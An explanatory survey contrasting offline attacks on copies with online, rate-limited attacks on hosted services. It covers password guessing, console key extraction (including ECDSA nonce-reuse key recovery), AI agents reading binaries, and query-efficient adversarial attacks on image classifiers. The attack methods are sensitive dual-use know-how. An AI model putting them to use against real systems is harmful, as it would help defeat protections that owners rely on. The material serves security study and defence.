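# Studying a copy offline versus probing a hosted service with limited queries

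## What it means to hold a copy or to send queries

Makers of software, games and artificial-intelligence models deliver their products in two ways. They can ship a copy that runs on the customer's machine, as console makers do with firmware (the built-in software that starts and controls a device) and game publishers do with a disc or a download. Or they can keep the product on their own computers and answer requests over a network, as banks do with their account systems and many AI companies do with their largest models. The choice matters for security because anyone who wants to defeat a protection usually has to make many attempts, and the two arrangements differ in who runs those attempts, who sees them and who can stop them.

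An artifact is the protected thing in a form that can be copied, such as a binary, a firmware image, a disc, or a file of model weights (the numbers that training sets and that determine a model's behaviour). Possession means having a working copy of the artifact on hardware the attacker controls. A hosted service runs on the defender's machines, and outsiders can reach it only by sending requests. A query is one request and its answer. In an online attack, every trial passes through the defender's system, while in an offline attack the trials run on machines the attacker controls, where the defender does not see or limit them. "Online" and "offline" do not refer to an internet connection here, so an attack that uses a thousand rented cloud machines to work through a stolen file is still offline.

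### Degrees of access

Black-box access lets someone see a system's answers but not its insides. White-box access lets them see all of the code, memory or weights and change them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses slightly different categories in its current taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), which separates what attackers can do from what they know.

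NIST's list of attacker capabilities includes query access, in which the attacker submits inputs and receives predictions as a customer of a cloud-hosted model does, and model control, in which the attacker changes the model's parameters. NIST also classifies attacks by the attacker's knowledge. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data and the architecture. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing and may have only query access. Gray-box attacks fall between these, as when the attacker has the model and its parameters but not its training data.

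By that wording, someone who downloads a model's weights without the training data is a gray-box attacker. The looser sense of "white-box" is more useful for most purposes in software security, since the holder of the weights can already read and alter everything that runs. NIST's separation of knowledge from control is still useful because someone can know a system well without controlling it, as when an engineer has read a server's source code but still has to send queries to it.

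Possession brings the following advantages:

- The number of trials has no limit except the attacker's own time, hardware and electricity.
- The attacker can make further copies and run trials on all of them at once.
- The internals lie open to inspection, including the intermediate steps between an input and its output.
- The attacker can modify the copy, for instance by deleting the check that stands in the way.
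- If a failed trial locks the program or erases a key, the attacker can restore an earlier state and try again.
- Nobody watches, so the defender may learn of the attack only when someone publishes or uses the result.

The defender of a hosted service can log what each account asks and when, limit how many queries an account may send in a given time, and ban an account or address that sends a query the system marks as bad. The defender can also change the answers by returning less detail, adding noise, or repairing a flaw overnight for every user at once. A maker who finds a flaw in a shipped product can issue a new version, but the copies attackers already have stay as they were.

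### Password guessing

A password login is a simple example because the same password can be attacked online or offline. For each account, a well-run site stores a random value, called a salt, and a hash instead of the password itself. The hash is the output of a function that is easy to compute but impractical to reverse, applied to the salt and password together. At each login, the server repeats the calculation and compares the result with the stored hash. An online attacker types guesses into the login page. An offline attacker has stolen the file of salts and hashes, and repeats the server's calculation on their own hardware, guess after guess, until an output matches.

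*Towards a Rigorous Statistical Analysis of Empirical Password Datasets* (2021) describes online and offline password attackers with one formula. Let pᵢ be the share of users who chose the i-th most popular password. An attacker with G guesses per account does best to try the G most popular passwords, and the expected share of accounts cracked is p₁ + p₂ + … + p_G. The strategy is the same in both settings, but G is small online, because the server can lock an account after several wrong attempts, while offline it depends on how much the attacker will spend on computing hashes.

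The effect is easiest to see with a random secret, where no value is more likely than another. A six-digit code has a million possibilities, so guessing it takes 500,000 tries on average. At ten tries an hour on a login page, that is 50,000 hours, or about 5.7 years. An attacker who has the hash of the code and hardware that computes 10⁹ hashes a second can try all million possibilities in a millisecond. The code would need about eighteen digits to last as long against that hardware as six digits last against the login page.

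People do not choose passwords at random, so the thresholds for passwords have to come from estimates of what attackers can manage. Florêncio, Herley and van Oorschot (2014), in *An Administrator’s Guide to Internet Password Research*, put the point of probable safety at about 10⁶ guesses for online attacks and about 10¹⁴ for offline ones. The offline figure is a budget divided by a number of accounts, and the same researchers give the sum in a later article, *Pushing on String*. A thousand graphics processors, each testing ten billion guesses a second for four months, make about 10²⁰ guesses. Spread over one million accounts, that is 10¹⁴ for each. (An earlier passage of the article puts the speed at one billion a second, which would give 10¹³; the authors themselves call their thresholds coarse.)

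The online threshold depends on how many guesses a server accepts. *Pushing on String* treats a hundred guesses per account as easy for an attacker and a thousand as somewhat harder. It finds few good reasons for a login system to accept hundreds of thousands, because owners who forget a password rarely try more than a dozen or so different ones. A million guesses in four months would mean a wrong password on the same account about every ten seconds, and the threshold assumes that somebody acts on such a pattern. A server with no limit that checks one password every ten milliseconds would get through a million guesses in 2 hours and 47 minutes.

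Extra password strength between the two thresholds adds no protection, because guessing attacks are either online, through the server, or offline, and none are of intermediate size. A password that survives 10⁷ guesses and one that survives 10¹³ will both withstand an online attack and fail against an offline one. Florêncio and colleagues add that at sites which store passwords in plain text or under reversible encryption, all strength above the online threshold is wasted, since someone who steals the password file doesn't need to guess.

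The argument is sound for a single site, but the gap is less fixed than the two round numbers suggest. Defenders can narrow it with a deliberately slow hash. If each check takes ten milliseconds, the same thousand processors can make about 10¹² guesses in four months. *Pushing on String* divides these among 100 accounts, which gives an offline threshold of 10¹⁰. Divided among a million accounts, as in the original estimate, they would allow only 10⁶ guesses each, and the gap would close. An attacker who wants one particular account can widen the gap by directing every guess at it. The article also leaves aside people who use one password at several sites, for whom extra strength that doesn't help at one site may still help at another.

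Real passwords are near the low end of the gap. For *The science of guessing*, Bonneau worked with Yahoo! to collect password statistics from 69,301,337 users over 48 hours in May 2011. His software hashed every password with a secret value, and the protocol required him to destroy that value before the analysis. This let him count how often each password occurred without being able to read it. He gives the results in bits, where n bits means that the passwords resist a given attack as well as a value chosen uniformly at random from 2ⁿ possibilities.

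The Yahoo! passwords provided 9.1 bits of security against an online attacker who tries ten guesses on each of many accounts, and 21.6 bits against an offline attacker who wants to compromise half of all accounts. Bonneau rounds these to 10 and 20 bits, and gives a rule of thumb that ten guesses per account compromise around 1 percent of accounts. His own measurement implies nearly 2 percent, and the most common password alone covered 1.08 percent. By his extrapolation, a list of roughly two million passwords in the right order would compromise half the accounts. The median password was therefore barely above the online threshold of 10⁶ guesses, and only about one fifty-millionth of the offline threshold.

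Yahoo! placed few restrictions on users' passwords, and Bonneau allows that a stricter policy might do better. But the evidence that a stricter policy does enough is poor. *Pushing on String* cites a study by Mazurek and colleagues of passwords at Carnegie Mellon University, which required at least eight characters and all four character types. Even under those rules, 48 percent of the passwords could be guessed within 10¹⁴ attempts.

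The current US standard for logins, NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), sets separate defences against the two attacks. Its chapter *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* limits services to 100 consecutive failed attempts with one password or other authenticator on an account, after which they must disable that authenticator. The chapter gives the example of a six-digit code, which 100 guesses would find once in 10,000 cases. It forbids rules about mixing character types and instead requires a blocklist of common passwords, long enough to cover those an attacker would try before reaching the limit. NIST considers a much longer list of little use, for the same reason that strength inside the gap is of little use.

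An attacker can get around a limit of this kind in two ways. First, the limit counts consecutive failures, and the standard recommends that the service disregard earlier failures once the owner logs in. Unless the service has other defences, an attacker can therefore keep making up to 99 guesses between one login and the next. Second, the limit applies to each account separately. An attacker who makes ten guesses on each of a million accounts stays far below the limit on all of them and, at Bonneau's measured rate, would get into about 18,000. A defender can detect such an attack only by looking at the log across accounts.

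The standard requires a salted hash to protect against offline guessing and recommends making it as slow as the service can tolerate. It also recommends a further step with a secret key that the service keeps apart from the password file, preferably in protected hardware. *Pushing on String* describes this step using a hardware security module, a device that performs calculations with a key and never releases it. For each account, the server stores a code that the module has computed from the password and the key. A guess can be tested only by submitting it to the module, which returns yes or no, so a thief who has only the file cannot test guesses offline and has to attack online.

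*SafeKeeper* (2017) extends the arrangement to cases where the site's operator is the attacker. It places the check inside a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor meant to keep code and data secret from the machine's owner, and allows 144 guesses per account per day. A search through 20 bits takes 2¹⁹ guesses on average, or about ten years at that rate. Very weak passwords are still guessed early, because a sensible attacker tries them first. Phones protect their unlock codes in a similar way, with an attempt counter inside the device that the attacker holds.

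### Kerckhoffs's principle and the rate limit

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs formulated a rule that cryptographers still follow: a system should remain secure even if everything about it except the key is public knowledge. The American mathematician Claude Shannon later shortened it to "the enemy knows the system". The rule matters in practice because designs leak when staff leave, devices get lost, or buyers study their copies. A defender can replace a leaked key in minutes, but replacing a leaked design may mean changing millions of products.

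A system that follows the rule can stay secure even when an attacker holds a copy. Suppose the attacker has an encrypted file and fully knows the cipher, but the key is a random 128-bit number stored elsewhere. At 10⁹ tries a second, finding the key would take more than 10²¹ years on average. Unlimited offline trials are very useful, however, when the secret is a six-digit code or a human-chosen password, because the set of likely values is small enough to search.

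A rate limit protects such small secrets without making them larger, and it is consistent with Kerckhoffs's rule because the limit itself need not be secret. NIST publishes the number 100 in a public document, and an attacker who reads it gains no extra guesses. The limit works because the counter runs on a machine that the attacker does not control, even if the attacker knows exactly how the counter works. Some hosted services also use hidden rules to spot abuse, which stop working well once attackers learn how to avoid triggering them. Those rules do rely on secrecy of design, so Kerckhoffs's objection applies to them.

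Kerckhoffs's principle allows a defender to keep only the key secret, which is difficult in a shipped product. A game that decrypts its own files, or a player that decrypts a film, needs the key at the moment of use. If the decryption happens on an ordinary computer that the customer controls, the key or something equivalent has to pass through that computer's memory. An attacker with a copy of the product then also holds the key, and the protection depends on how hard it is to find.

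## How a copy is taken apart

Reverse engineering means working out how a finished product functions without its source code or design documents. People do it to find keys, remove checks, repair old software or examine malware. Most of this work uses the steps below, though analysts repeat them several times and not always in this order. Each step requires something that the operator of a hosted service does not give to users.

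### From image to experiment

The analyst first needs an image, an exact copy of the code, which a customer of a hosted service doesn't get. On a console, the analyst usually makes a firmware dump by reading out the storage chip, either through its pins or with a program that already runs on the device. If the stored code is encrypted, a memory dump may work instead, because the processor can run only decrypted code and the decrypted copy is often in memory. Many PC programs are packed, so a small routine decompresses or decrypts the rest of the program at start-up. The analyst lets this routine finish and saves the result.

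A disassembler turns the machine code into readable processor instructions, and a decompiler reconstructs something closer to source code. Compilers discard most names and comments, so the analyst has to work out what each function does and label it. The work is slow, but it exposes every branch of the program, including those that ordinary inputs never reach. Someone limited to queries can discover a branch only by sending an input that triggers it.

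Some questions are easier to answer by running the code. A debugger lets the analyst pause a program at any instruction and look at its memory. An emulator, which imitates a device's hardware in software, allows the same for console code and can record every instruction and memory access. Analysts have also used such recordings to extract keys hidden in programs. A customer of a hosted service gets only the final answer and perhaps how long it took.

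With an emulator or a writable storage chip, the analyst can also take snapshots. A snapshot saves the machine's complete state at one moment, such as just before a password check, and the analyst can start thousands of trials from there. Restoring the snapshot undoes a failed trial, unless the trial increased a counter that the analyst cannot reset, such as one in a protected chip or on a hosted service's server.

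After a maker repairs a flaw, an analyst can compare the old and new releases to see which functions changed and often what was wrong with them. The flaw is still open on every device whose owner has not updated. Outsiders cannot make this comparison with a hosted service because they have neither version.

An analyst with a copy can change one part of the program and observe the effect. Altering a single instruction shows whether anything depends on it, and removing a check shows what the check was blocking. Users of a hosted service can make such changes only to their inputs.

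### Reading a secret off the Xbox's bus

Microsoft's original Xbox, released in 2001, started in stages. A 512-byte boot block decrypted a bootloader, the bootloader decrypted the kernel (the core of the operating system), and the kernel checked the games. The encrypted bootloader and kernel were stored in an ordinary flash memory chip, while the boot block, which contained the bootloader's key, was inside one of the console's main custom chips. In *Keeping Secrets in Hardware*, Huang (2002) describes how he recovered the boot block as a graduate student at MIT.

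Huang began with a dump of the flash chip and followed the code from the processor's starting point. He found a plausible decryption routine, but its output was noise because the routine was a decoy Microsoft had put there. He realised this when he overwrote the starting point in the flash chip and the console still started as before, so the processor had to be taking its first instructions from somewhere else. He made further changes of this kind and learned how far the hidden block extended.

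Huang tapped the link between the console's two main support chips, which had only ten signals and carried the hidden code unencrypted to the processor. The design relied on the link's speed to keep people out. Opening the custom chip instead would have required an electron microscope and specialist help, and tapping the main memory would have meant connecting to at least 128 data lines that the key might never have crossed. Commercial analysers for this type of link cost more than $25,000, so Huang designed a small board, soldered it to the link and recorded the traffic with a programmable chip left over from his thesis work. He developed the tap in three weeks of spare time, for about $50 a board.

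The recording contained data without addresses. Huang searched the flash dump for each piece and assumed that any piece missing from it was hidden code. He used the decoy, which had the same general layout as the real block, to put the pieces in order. He then disassembled the code and found that it used a known cipher, RC4, with a 128-bit key, but he did not know where in the block the key began. So he tried each run of 16 consecutive bytes in the recording as the key and examined the statistics of the output, since only the right key would produce recognisable code instead of noise. This was feasible because a 16-byte key can start at only 497 places in a 512-byte block, whereas a search of all possible keys would have had to cover 2¹²⁸.

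The same key encrypted and decrypted the bootloader, and the boot block checked only for a fixed 32-bit value near the bootloader's end. Anyone who knew the key and that value could therefore write a bootloader that every Xbox would accept. According to an addendum to the memo, another hacker had meanwhile found an attack that needed no key, in which unencrypted set-up commands in the flash chip made the console abandon the boot sequence before the decryption and run other code. Huang recommended that consoles check a digital signature instead. The maker signs its software with a private key that it never ships, and each console holds only the public key for checking. Someone who reads everything in the console still cannot sign replacement software.

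### Computing the PlayStation 3 key from its signatures

Sony's PlayStation 3, released in 2006, used signatures of this kind. It also decrypted its code on an isolated processor core, hidden from the operating system. In December 2010, the group fail0verflow explained at a hacker congress how the scheme had failed. The slides from the talk are titled *Console Hacking 2010* (bushing, marcan and colleagues, 2010).

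An earlier attack through the USB port had given outsiders control of the operating system, though not of the isolated core. This let them make the console decrypt any of its own code on request. Running protected code as it stands, instead of extracting its secret, is called code lifting. The group also wanted the keys, and got the decryption keys through a bug in a loader, which copied a list into its protected memory without checking the list's stated length. These keys could decrypt Sony's files but could not sign new ones.

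The signing key had never left Sony, but its signatures were on every console. To sign a file under the scheme, called ECDSA, the signer reduces the file to a number z and picks a random number k for that one signature. The signature is a pair of numbers, r and s. The first depends only on k and on public constants. With d as the private key and n as a public prime number, the second is

s = (z + r·d)/k modulo n

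"Modulo n" means that only the remainder after division by n counts. One signature gives an outsider one equation with two unknowns, k and d. If the signer uses the same k for two files, both signatures have the same r, so anyone who compares them can see the mistake. Subtracting one equation from the other removes r·d:

s₁ − s₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/k, and therefore k = (z₁ − z₂)/(s₁ − s₂)

With k known, the first signature gives the private key:

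d = (s₁·k − z₁)/r

An example with small numbers shows that this works. Let n be 23, the private key d be 7 and the repeated k be 5, and suppose k gives r = 9. Then r·d is 63, which leaves 17 when divided by 23. For a file with z₁ = 14, the sum 14 + 17 = 31 leaves 8, so s₁ is 20, because 5 × 20 = 100 also leaves 8. For a file with z₂ = 4, the sum is 21, so s₂ is 18, because 5 × 18 = 90 leaves 21. An outsider sees only the two files and the pairs (9, 20) and (9, 18). The z values differ by 10 and the s values by 2, so k = 10/2 = 5. Then s₁·k − z₁ = 100 − 14 = 86, which leaves 17. This matches r·d, so d is 7, because 9 × 7 = 63 also leaves 17.

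Real values of n have dozens of digits, but the calculation is just as short and involves no guessing. A comment quoted in a newsgroup thread by Grieu and Desperrier (2011) suggests that each of Sony's signing keys had its own fixed k. If so, any two files signed with the same key were enough for the calculation.

This last step needed no white-box access. If a hosted service signed its answers with the same fault, anyone with two of those answers could compute its key. But the operator could correct the fault and change the key within a day. On the PlayStation 3, the loader at the root of the chain could not be updated or revoked, according to bushing and colleagues. Within days of the talk, another hacker, GeoHot, published the root key. SiliconANGLE's *Cryptography fail for Sony Playstation 3* (2011) reported that the key could be used to sign any code as if it came from Sony.

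The PlayStation 3 had nevertheless lasted four years before it was hacked. The group's table gives four months for the original Xbox, one month for Nintendo's Wii and 11 days for the first iPhone. The group says hobbyists had little reason to attack the PlayStation 3 while Sony officially let them run Linux on it. The console lasted 12 months after Sony began to withdraw that option. This explanation suits the hackers, who wanted to separate their work from piracy, but the dates are at least consistent with it.

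### Why one success serves everyone

In both cases the first success took much more skill and time than repeating it. Nobody after Huang had to build a tap board, because the Xbox key was the same in every console. The Register's *MIT grad student shows how to read Xbox security key* says "if you've got one, you've got them all". The PlayStation 3 key is a number that fits in a short message. Attackers can also package a finding as a program or plug-in device that people can use without understanding how it works.

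Makers can limit the damage by giving each device its own keys, so that a key extracted from one device works only on that device. The Wii, the Xbox 360 and the PlayStation 3 all had such keys. But the same disc has to run on every console of a model, so all of them must accept the same signature. The PlayStation 3's per-console keys therefore gave no protection once the key used to make those signatures became public.

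Publishing a flaw can also harm a hosted service. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* found that full disclosure of flaws, compared with limited disclosure, made attacks spread faster and reach more of the target population. The operator of a hosted service can end the spread by repairing the server, but console owners who want to run their own software have good reason not to install an update that fixes the flaw.

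### How much of the work AI agents can do

Reverse engineering mostly takes skilled human time. *Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI agents, which are language models that use software tools on their own, can read compiled code. Nine models were given two small programs, one with a custom encrypted protocol and one that managed encrypted files. In an earlier study, human analysts had worked on the same programs, and experts had scored their write-ups on seven points of understanding for each program. The agents used IDA Pro, a standard disassembler, through 61 tools, and each model made five attempts at each program. Like the human analysts, the agents could read the code but not run it.

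GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 matched the top human group on both programs, in that the test ruled out an average shortfall of more than one point in seven. The other six models were less consistent. Some open-weight models improved substantially when given richer versions of the code. The researchers detected no significant change for the frontier models. Ordinary decompiler output may already be good enough for those models, but a comparison of five runs with five others would easily miss a modest gain.

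Kimi K3's result matters for an attacker who wants to stay unseen. Someone who sends a stolen binary to a hosted model becomes a customer whose requests the provider can log and refuse. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, one whose weights are published for anyone to download, so an attacker with enough hardware can do this part of the work offline too. (The researchers themselves reached it through a hosting company.)

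The strong agents fetched code from all over the program and seldom looked at it again, whereas people kept returning to functions they had already read. The agents' approach requires the code to fit in the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. Doria and colleagues measured 4,000 real programs against a window of one million tokens (word fragments). Between 1.9 and 39.1 percent were too large even when decompiled, depending on the group of programs, and disassembled code took up about twice as much room.

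Models do worse on other tasks. *REBENCH* (2026) tests whether they can recover the names and data types that compilers discard. It uses 96 software projects compiled for several processor types and reports that models still have difficulty. An analyst can often understand a program without exact names, which may explain part of the difference.

Doria and colleagues credit the agents with an enormous advantage in speed, but their test measured understanding and did not measure how many days an agent would save on a real target. The two programs were compact puzzles. A commercial game protected by an anti-tamper system such as Denuvo is far larger, and the protection is designed to make this kind of reading difficult. There is good evidence that agents can do a skilled analyst's reading of small programs, but much less evidence that they can do it for large, protected ones.

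### What defenders gain from open copies

Customers, academics and competitors study copies with the same tools as attackers, and some of them report flaws that would otherwise remain until an attacker found them. A maker who hides the product to hinder attackers may therefore also lose free testing. Ross Anderson, in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, argues that these two effects cancel exactly under certain conditions.

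His model comes from the study of software reliability. Testers try a system at random and repair each bug they find. The chance that bug i survives t hours of testing is e^(−Eᵢt), where Eᵢ is the rate at which testing exposes it. In a large system with many bugs of different rates, the overall failure rate then falls roughly as K/t, where K depends on the quality of the original code. If closing the system makes every bug λ times harder to find, t hours of testing find only as many bugs as t/λ hours would have found in the open system. More bugs remain, and someone with full access would meet failures at the rate λK/t. But the attacker is also λ times slower, which brings the rate back to K/t.

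If K = 1, λ = 5 and the system is tested for 10,000 hours, an attacker needs about 10,000 hours to find a flaw in the open system. In the closed system, the same testing is only as effective as 2,000 hours with full access, so an attacker with full access would need about 2,000 hours to find a remaining flaw. An attacker without full access takes five times as long, which is again about 10,000 hours.

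The result depends on λ being the same for both sides. If an operator tests a hosted service using its source code, while outsiders can only send queries, the operator gets the full value of the 10,000 hours and still slows the attacker by a factor of five, to 50,000 hours. In the similar case of a vendor that tests with source code but releases the program without it, Anderson expects the advantage to fade, because tens of thousands of outside testers soon outweigh a few dozen insiders, even if λ is 100. The advantage fades this way only if outsiders do most of the testing and report what they find.

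The model also assumes that bugs are numerous and independent, people find them at random, and makers fix them at once. Anderson lists many ways these assumptions fail. IBM, by one account he cites, fixed mainframe bugs the eighth time customers reported them. Flaws can also be related. The processors that protect cash-machine PINs had attracted little outside attention for about 20 years when researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, and many more quickly followed. The number of hostile testers can also jump. When Sky TV encrypted the channel that showed *Star Trek*, German students who could no longer watch it legally worked hard to break the encryption. fail0verflow says much the same happened with Linux on the PlayStation 3.

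Anderson's most serious exception is that an attacker needs only one flaw. Suppose a system has a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours to find on average. An attacker will find one in about 1,000 hours, but a defender who has spent a million hours testing has only about one chance in a thousand of having found that same bug. The model also leaves out secrets like the Xbox key, because it covers only flaws that a maker can repair after discovery, and a key already in every console cannot be repaired.

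*What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001), by a law professor and former White House privacy official, asks when secrecy helps. It compares a hidden defence to a pit covered with leaves, which may catch the first intruder but which later ones walk around. The defence's value depends on whether attackers can try repeatedly, whether they learn from each attempt, and whether they tell one another. With packaged software, they can do all three. If eleven of twelve ways into a program make it freeze permanently, an attacker with a dozen copies can still try every way in, though one with a single copy runs a serious risk. Microsoft's decoy boot block was a hidden defence of this kind. It confused Huang for a while, then helped him order his data, and it could no longer surprise anyone once he had published his work.

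Swire adds that a defender can fill in old pits and dig new ones between attacks, so that every attack is like the first. The operator of a hosted service can do this by changing its hidden rules, but the maker of a shipped copy cannot. In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, Swire (2004) also argues that openness is best when it teaches defenders a lot and attackers little, as open-source advocates assume. Secrecy is best in the reverse case, which he associates with the military. The case for openness assumes that disclosure leads to better defences and that other users receive them. Publishing the PlayStation 3 key did neither for the consoles already sold.

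The model ranks these effects only as high or low, so, as Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) points out, it cannot settle cases where disclosure greatly helps both attackers and defenders. Aitel (2004), writing to Swire on a security mailing list, objected that people notice a stolen chair but may not notice a computer break-in. A defender who misses the attack does not know to move the pit. Swire also treats firewalls, which screen traffic into a network, much like packaged software, because attackers can probe both easily and often. But probing a firewall is an online attack, and an operator who watches for it can make it harder.

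## Attacking a machine-learning model with and without its weights

A trained model is harder to read than a console's firmware. It has millions or billions of weights instead of functions an analyst could label, and looking at the weights rarely reveals which inputs the model will get wrong. Someone who has the weights can calculate those inputs, while someone who can only send queries has to estimate them from the model's answers. Someone with the weights could also change them, but most research on fooling models changes only the input.

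An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberate change that makes a model give a wrong answer. Much of the research uses image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed set of classes. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) describes the attack as an optimisation problem. Let x be the image, y its correct label and θ the model's weights. The loss L(θ, x, y) measures the model's error, and training adjusts θ to reduce it. The attacker keeps θ fixed and looks for a change δ that makes L(θ, x + δ, y) as large as possible without changing any pixel value by more than a small limit ε. An untargeted attack can produce any wrong label, while a targeted attack has to produce a particular one, which is harder.

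### The gradient step

A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels contains 150,528 values, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue one. The attacker needs to know whether to raise or lower each of them. With the weights, this takes one forward pass, which computes the loss, and one backward pass, which works back through the model's layers and gives the derivative of the loss for every value at once. This list of derivatives is the gradient. The attacker then changes the image as follows:

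xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))

Here xₜ is the image after t steps, ∇ₓL is the gradient with respect to the image, and α is the step size. The sign function replaces each derivative with +1 or −1. If a value is more than ε from its original, the projection Π moves it back to that limit. Suppose a value starts at 0.500 on a scale from 0 to 1, with ε = 0.03 and α = 0.01, and its derivative stays positive. After three steps it reaches 0.530. A fourth step would take it to 0.540, so the projection returns it to 0.530.

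This method is called projected gradient descent, although here it increases the loss. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses were all similar. They conjectured that no other attack based only on gradients would do much better.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) had introduced a single-step version and explained why such small changes are enough. Suppose a model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If the average size of a weight is m, and each of the n values moves by ε in the direction given by the sign of its weight, the total shifts by εmn. With n = 150,528, m = 0.01 and ε = 0.007, which is about the smallest step an ordinary image file can store, the shift is 10.5. If the attacker chose the directions at random, most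 of the changes would cancel out, and the typical shift would be about 0.03. Knowing the signs therefore makes the attack nearly 400 times stronger in this example. Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they behave linearly enough to show the same effect.

### Estimating the gradient from scores

An attacker without the weights can still estimate the gradient if the service returns a score for each class. They query the original image once, then query it again with one value slightly raised, and measure how much the score changes. Repeating this for every value takes 150,529 queries and gives one crude estimate. An attack of 40 steps would need about six million queries. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) reports that Google's image service allowed 1,800 requests a minute. At that rate, the attack would take 56 hours.

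A more accurate estimate uses two queries per value, one with the value slightly raised and one with it slightly lowered. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) calculated in *ZOO* that this would take 536,406 queries for Inception-v3, a classifier that takes a larger input image. They avoided most of those queries by updating a few values at a time, starting with the most important ones.

Changing all the values at once in a random direction takes even fewer queries. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) compared the target's scores for an image with a random pattern added and with the same pattern subtracted. They averaged many such patterns, giving positive weight to those that raised the score and negative weight to those that lowered it. The resulting estimate is noisy, but the attack needs only a roughly correct direction.

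They ran targeted attacks on Inception-v3 with three forms of answer:

| What the attacker sees | Median queries | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for all classes | 11,550 | 99.2% |
| Top label and its score | 49,624 | 93.6% |
| Top label only | about 2.7 million | 90% |

When the attacker could see all the scores, a complete attack took fewer than a twentieth of the queries needed for a single estimate made one value at a time. When only the top label had a score, the attacker had to start with a picture of the target class, so that the target's score was visible, and gradually blend in the original. With no scores, the attacker added random noise to each candidate image and counted how often the target label survived, so each substitute score took many queries. At $2.40 per thousand queries, a price Ilyas and colleagues quote for another commercial service, the median attacks in these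 three settings would have cost about $28, $119 and $6,500.

Some later attacks don't estimate gradients. Square Attack changes square patches of the image at random and keeps the changes that help. *Reinforcement Learning Platform for Adversarial Black-box Attacks with Custom Distortion Filters* (2025) lists Square Attack at an average of 401 queries and a 99.8 percent success rate for untargeted attacks on the classifier ResNet-50. A service that returns scores therefore cannot treat 150,529 queries, the number a naive method needs, as the minimum for an attack.

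### Searching along the boundary

If a service returns only a label, a tiny change to the image usually leaves that label the same, so the attacker learns nothing. The exception is at the decision boundary, where the model switches from one label to another. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the Boundary Attack, which searches along this boundary. It starts from an image that already has a wrong label, such as random noise. In each round it tries a random sideways step that keeps the same distance from the original image, then a small step towards the original. If the label is still wrong, the attacker keeps the new image. Eventually the image looks like the original to a person, but the model still mislabels it.

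The Boundary Attack found changes about as small as those found with full access to the model. For untargeted attacks on Inception-v3, the median squared distance from the original was 6.5 × 10⁻⁸, compared with 5.2 × 10⁻⁸ and 7.6 × 10⁻⁸ for two strong gradient attacks. But it needed over 100,000 queries to find small changes reliably, as Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) report in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*.

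HopSkipJump gets more information from each query. It first finds the boundary by binary search between the original and a mislabelled image, so ten queries narrow the position to about a thousandth of the distance between them. At the boundary it tries B small random changes, u₁ to u_B, and estimates the best direction as

(φ₁u₁ + φ₂u₂ + … + φ_Bu_B)/B

where φ is +1 if the changed image has a wrong label and −1 if it has the right one. The average points roughly away from the correct label. The attacker takes a step that way and searches for the boundary again. The Boundary Attack discards its failed steps, whereas HopSkipJump uses the failures in its estimate.

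*ADBA* (2024) saves further queries by comparing two directions without locating the boundary exactly. If a change of a given size fools the model in one direction but not in the other, the first direction is better. *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings* (2025) puts practical limits at a few hundred to a few thousand queries and presents a targeted attack designed for fewer than 1,000 queries.

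Debenedetti and colleagues estimate the overall improvement since the Boundary Attack at a factor of 10 to 1,000, depending heavily on how close the final image has to be to the original. When they ran several attacks on ResNet-50 until the median image came within a fixed overall distance of the original, the Boundary Attack needed only 4,555 queries and HopSkipJump needed 1,752. When they instead limited the change to each value, HopSkipJump needed 3,591 queries and a newer attack, RayS, needed 328. In every attack, at least half the queries returned the label the attacker wanted to avoid, which matters if the service penalizes such queries.

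### Attacks carried over from a surrogate

An attacker can also avoid most of the queries by running the gradient attack on a surrogate model and sending the resulting image to the hosted service. This can work because models trained on the same task often make the same mistakes, even if their designs or training data differ. The surrogate may be a model the attacker has downloaded, trained on similar data, or trained on the target's outputs.

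Goodfellow and colleagues measured this transfer between two models that recognised handwritten digits, one of which they had trained to resist such attacks. The ordinary model misclassified 40.9 percent of the images made with the resistant one, less than half the 89.4 percent error rate that a direct attack caused in an ordinary model of this kind.

Attacks built on a surrogate model vary widely in how well they transfer to the target. Brendel and colleagues cite work in which attacks built on several surrogates at once succeeded up to 100 percent of the time in some settings. Ilyas and colleagues note that targeted attacks often fail to transfer, perhaps because two models can share a weakness without confusing the same pair of classes. An attacker can also combine a surrogate with queries to the target. The Biased Boundary Attack, which Chen, Jordan and Wainwright describe, uses a surrogate's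 gradient to choose promising directions and then tests them on the target. This greatly reduces the number of queries if the two models are similar enough.

### Defences that hide the gradient

Because gradients help attackers, many defenders have tried to make them useless. For example, if a model rounds its scores to whole percentages, a tiny change to the image usually leaves the rounded score the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Other defences add randomness, which makes the gradient noisy. Neither method removes the images that the model gets wrong.

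An attacker can find those images by other means. Brendel and colleagues used the Boundary Attack to break defensive distillation, which hides a model's gradients by retraining it on an earlier model's scores. The attack needed only the final label, so hiding the gradients did not stop it. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes an influential study by Athalye and colleagues, which found that most proposed defences relied on obscured gradients, often without their designers realising it, and that attackers could easily get around these defences.

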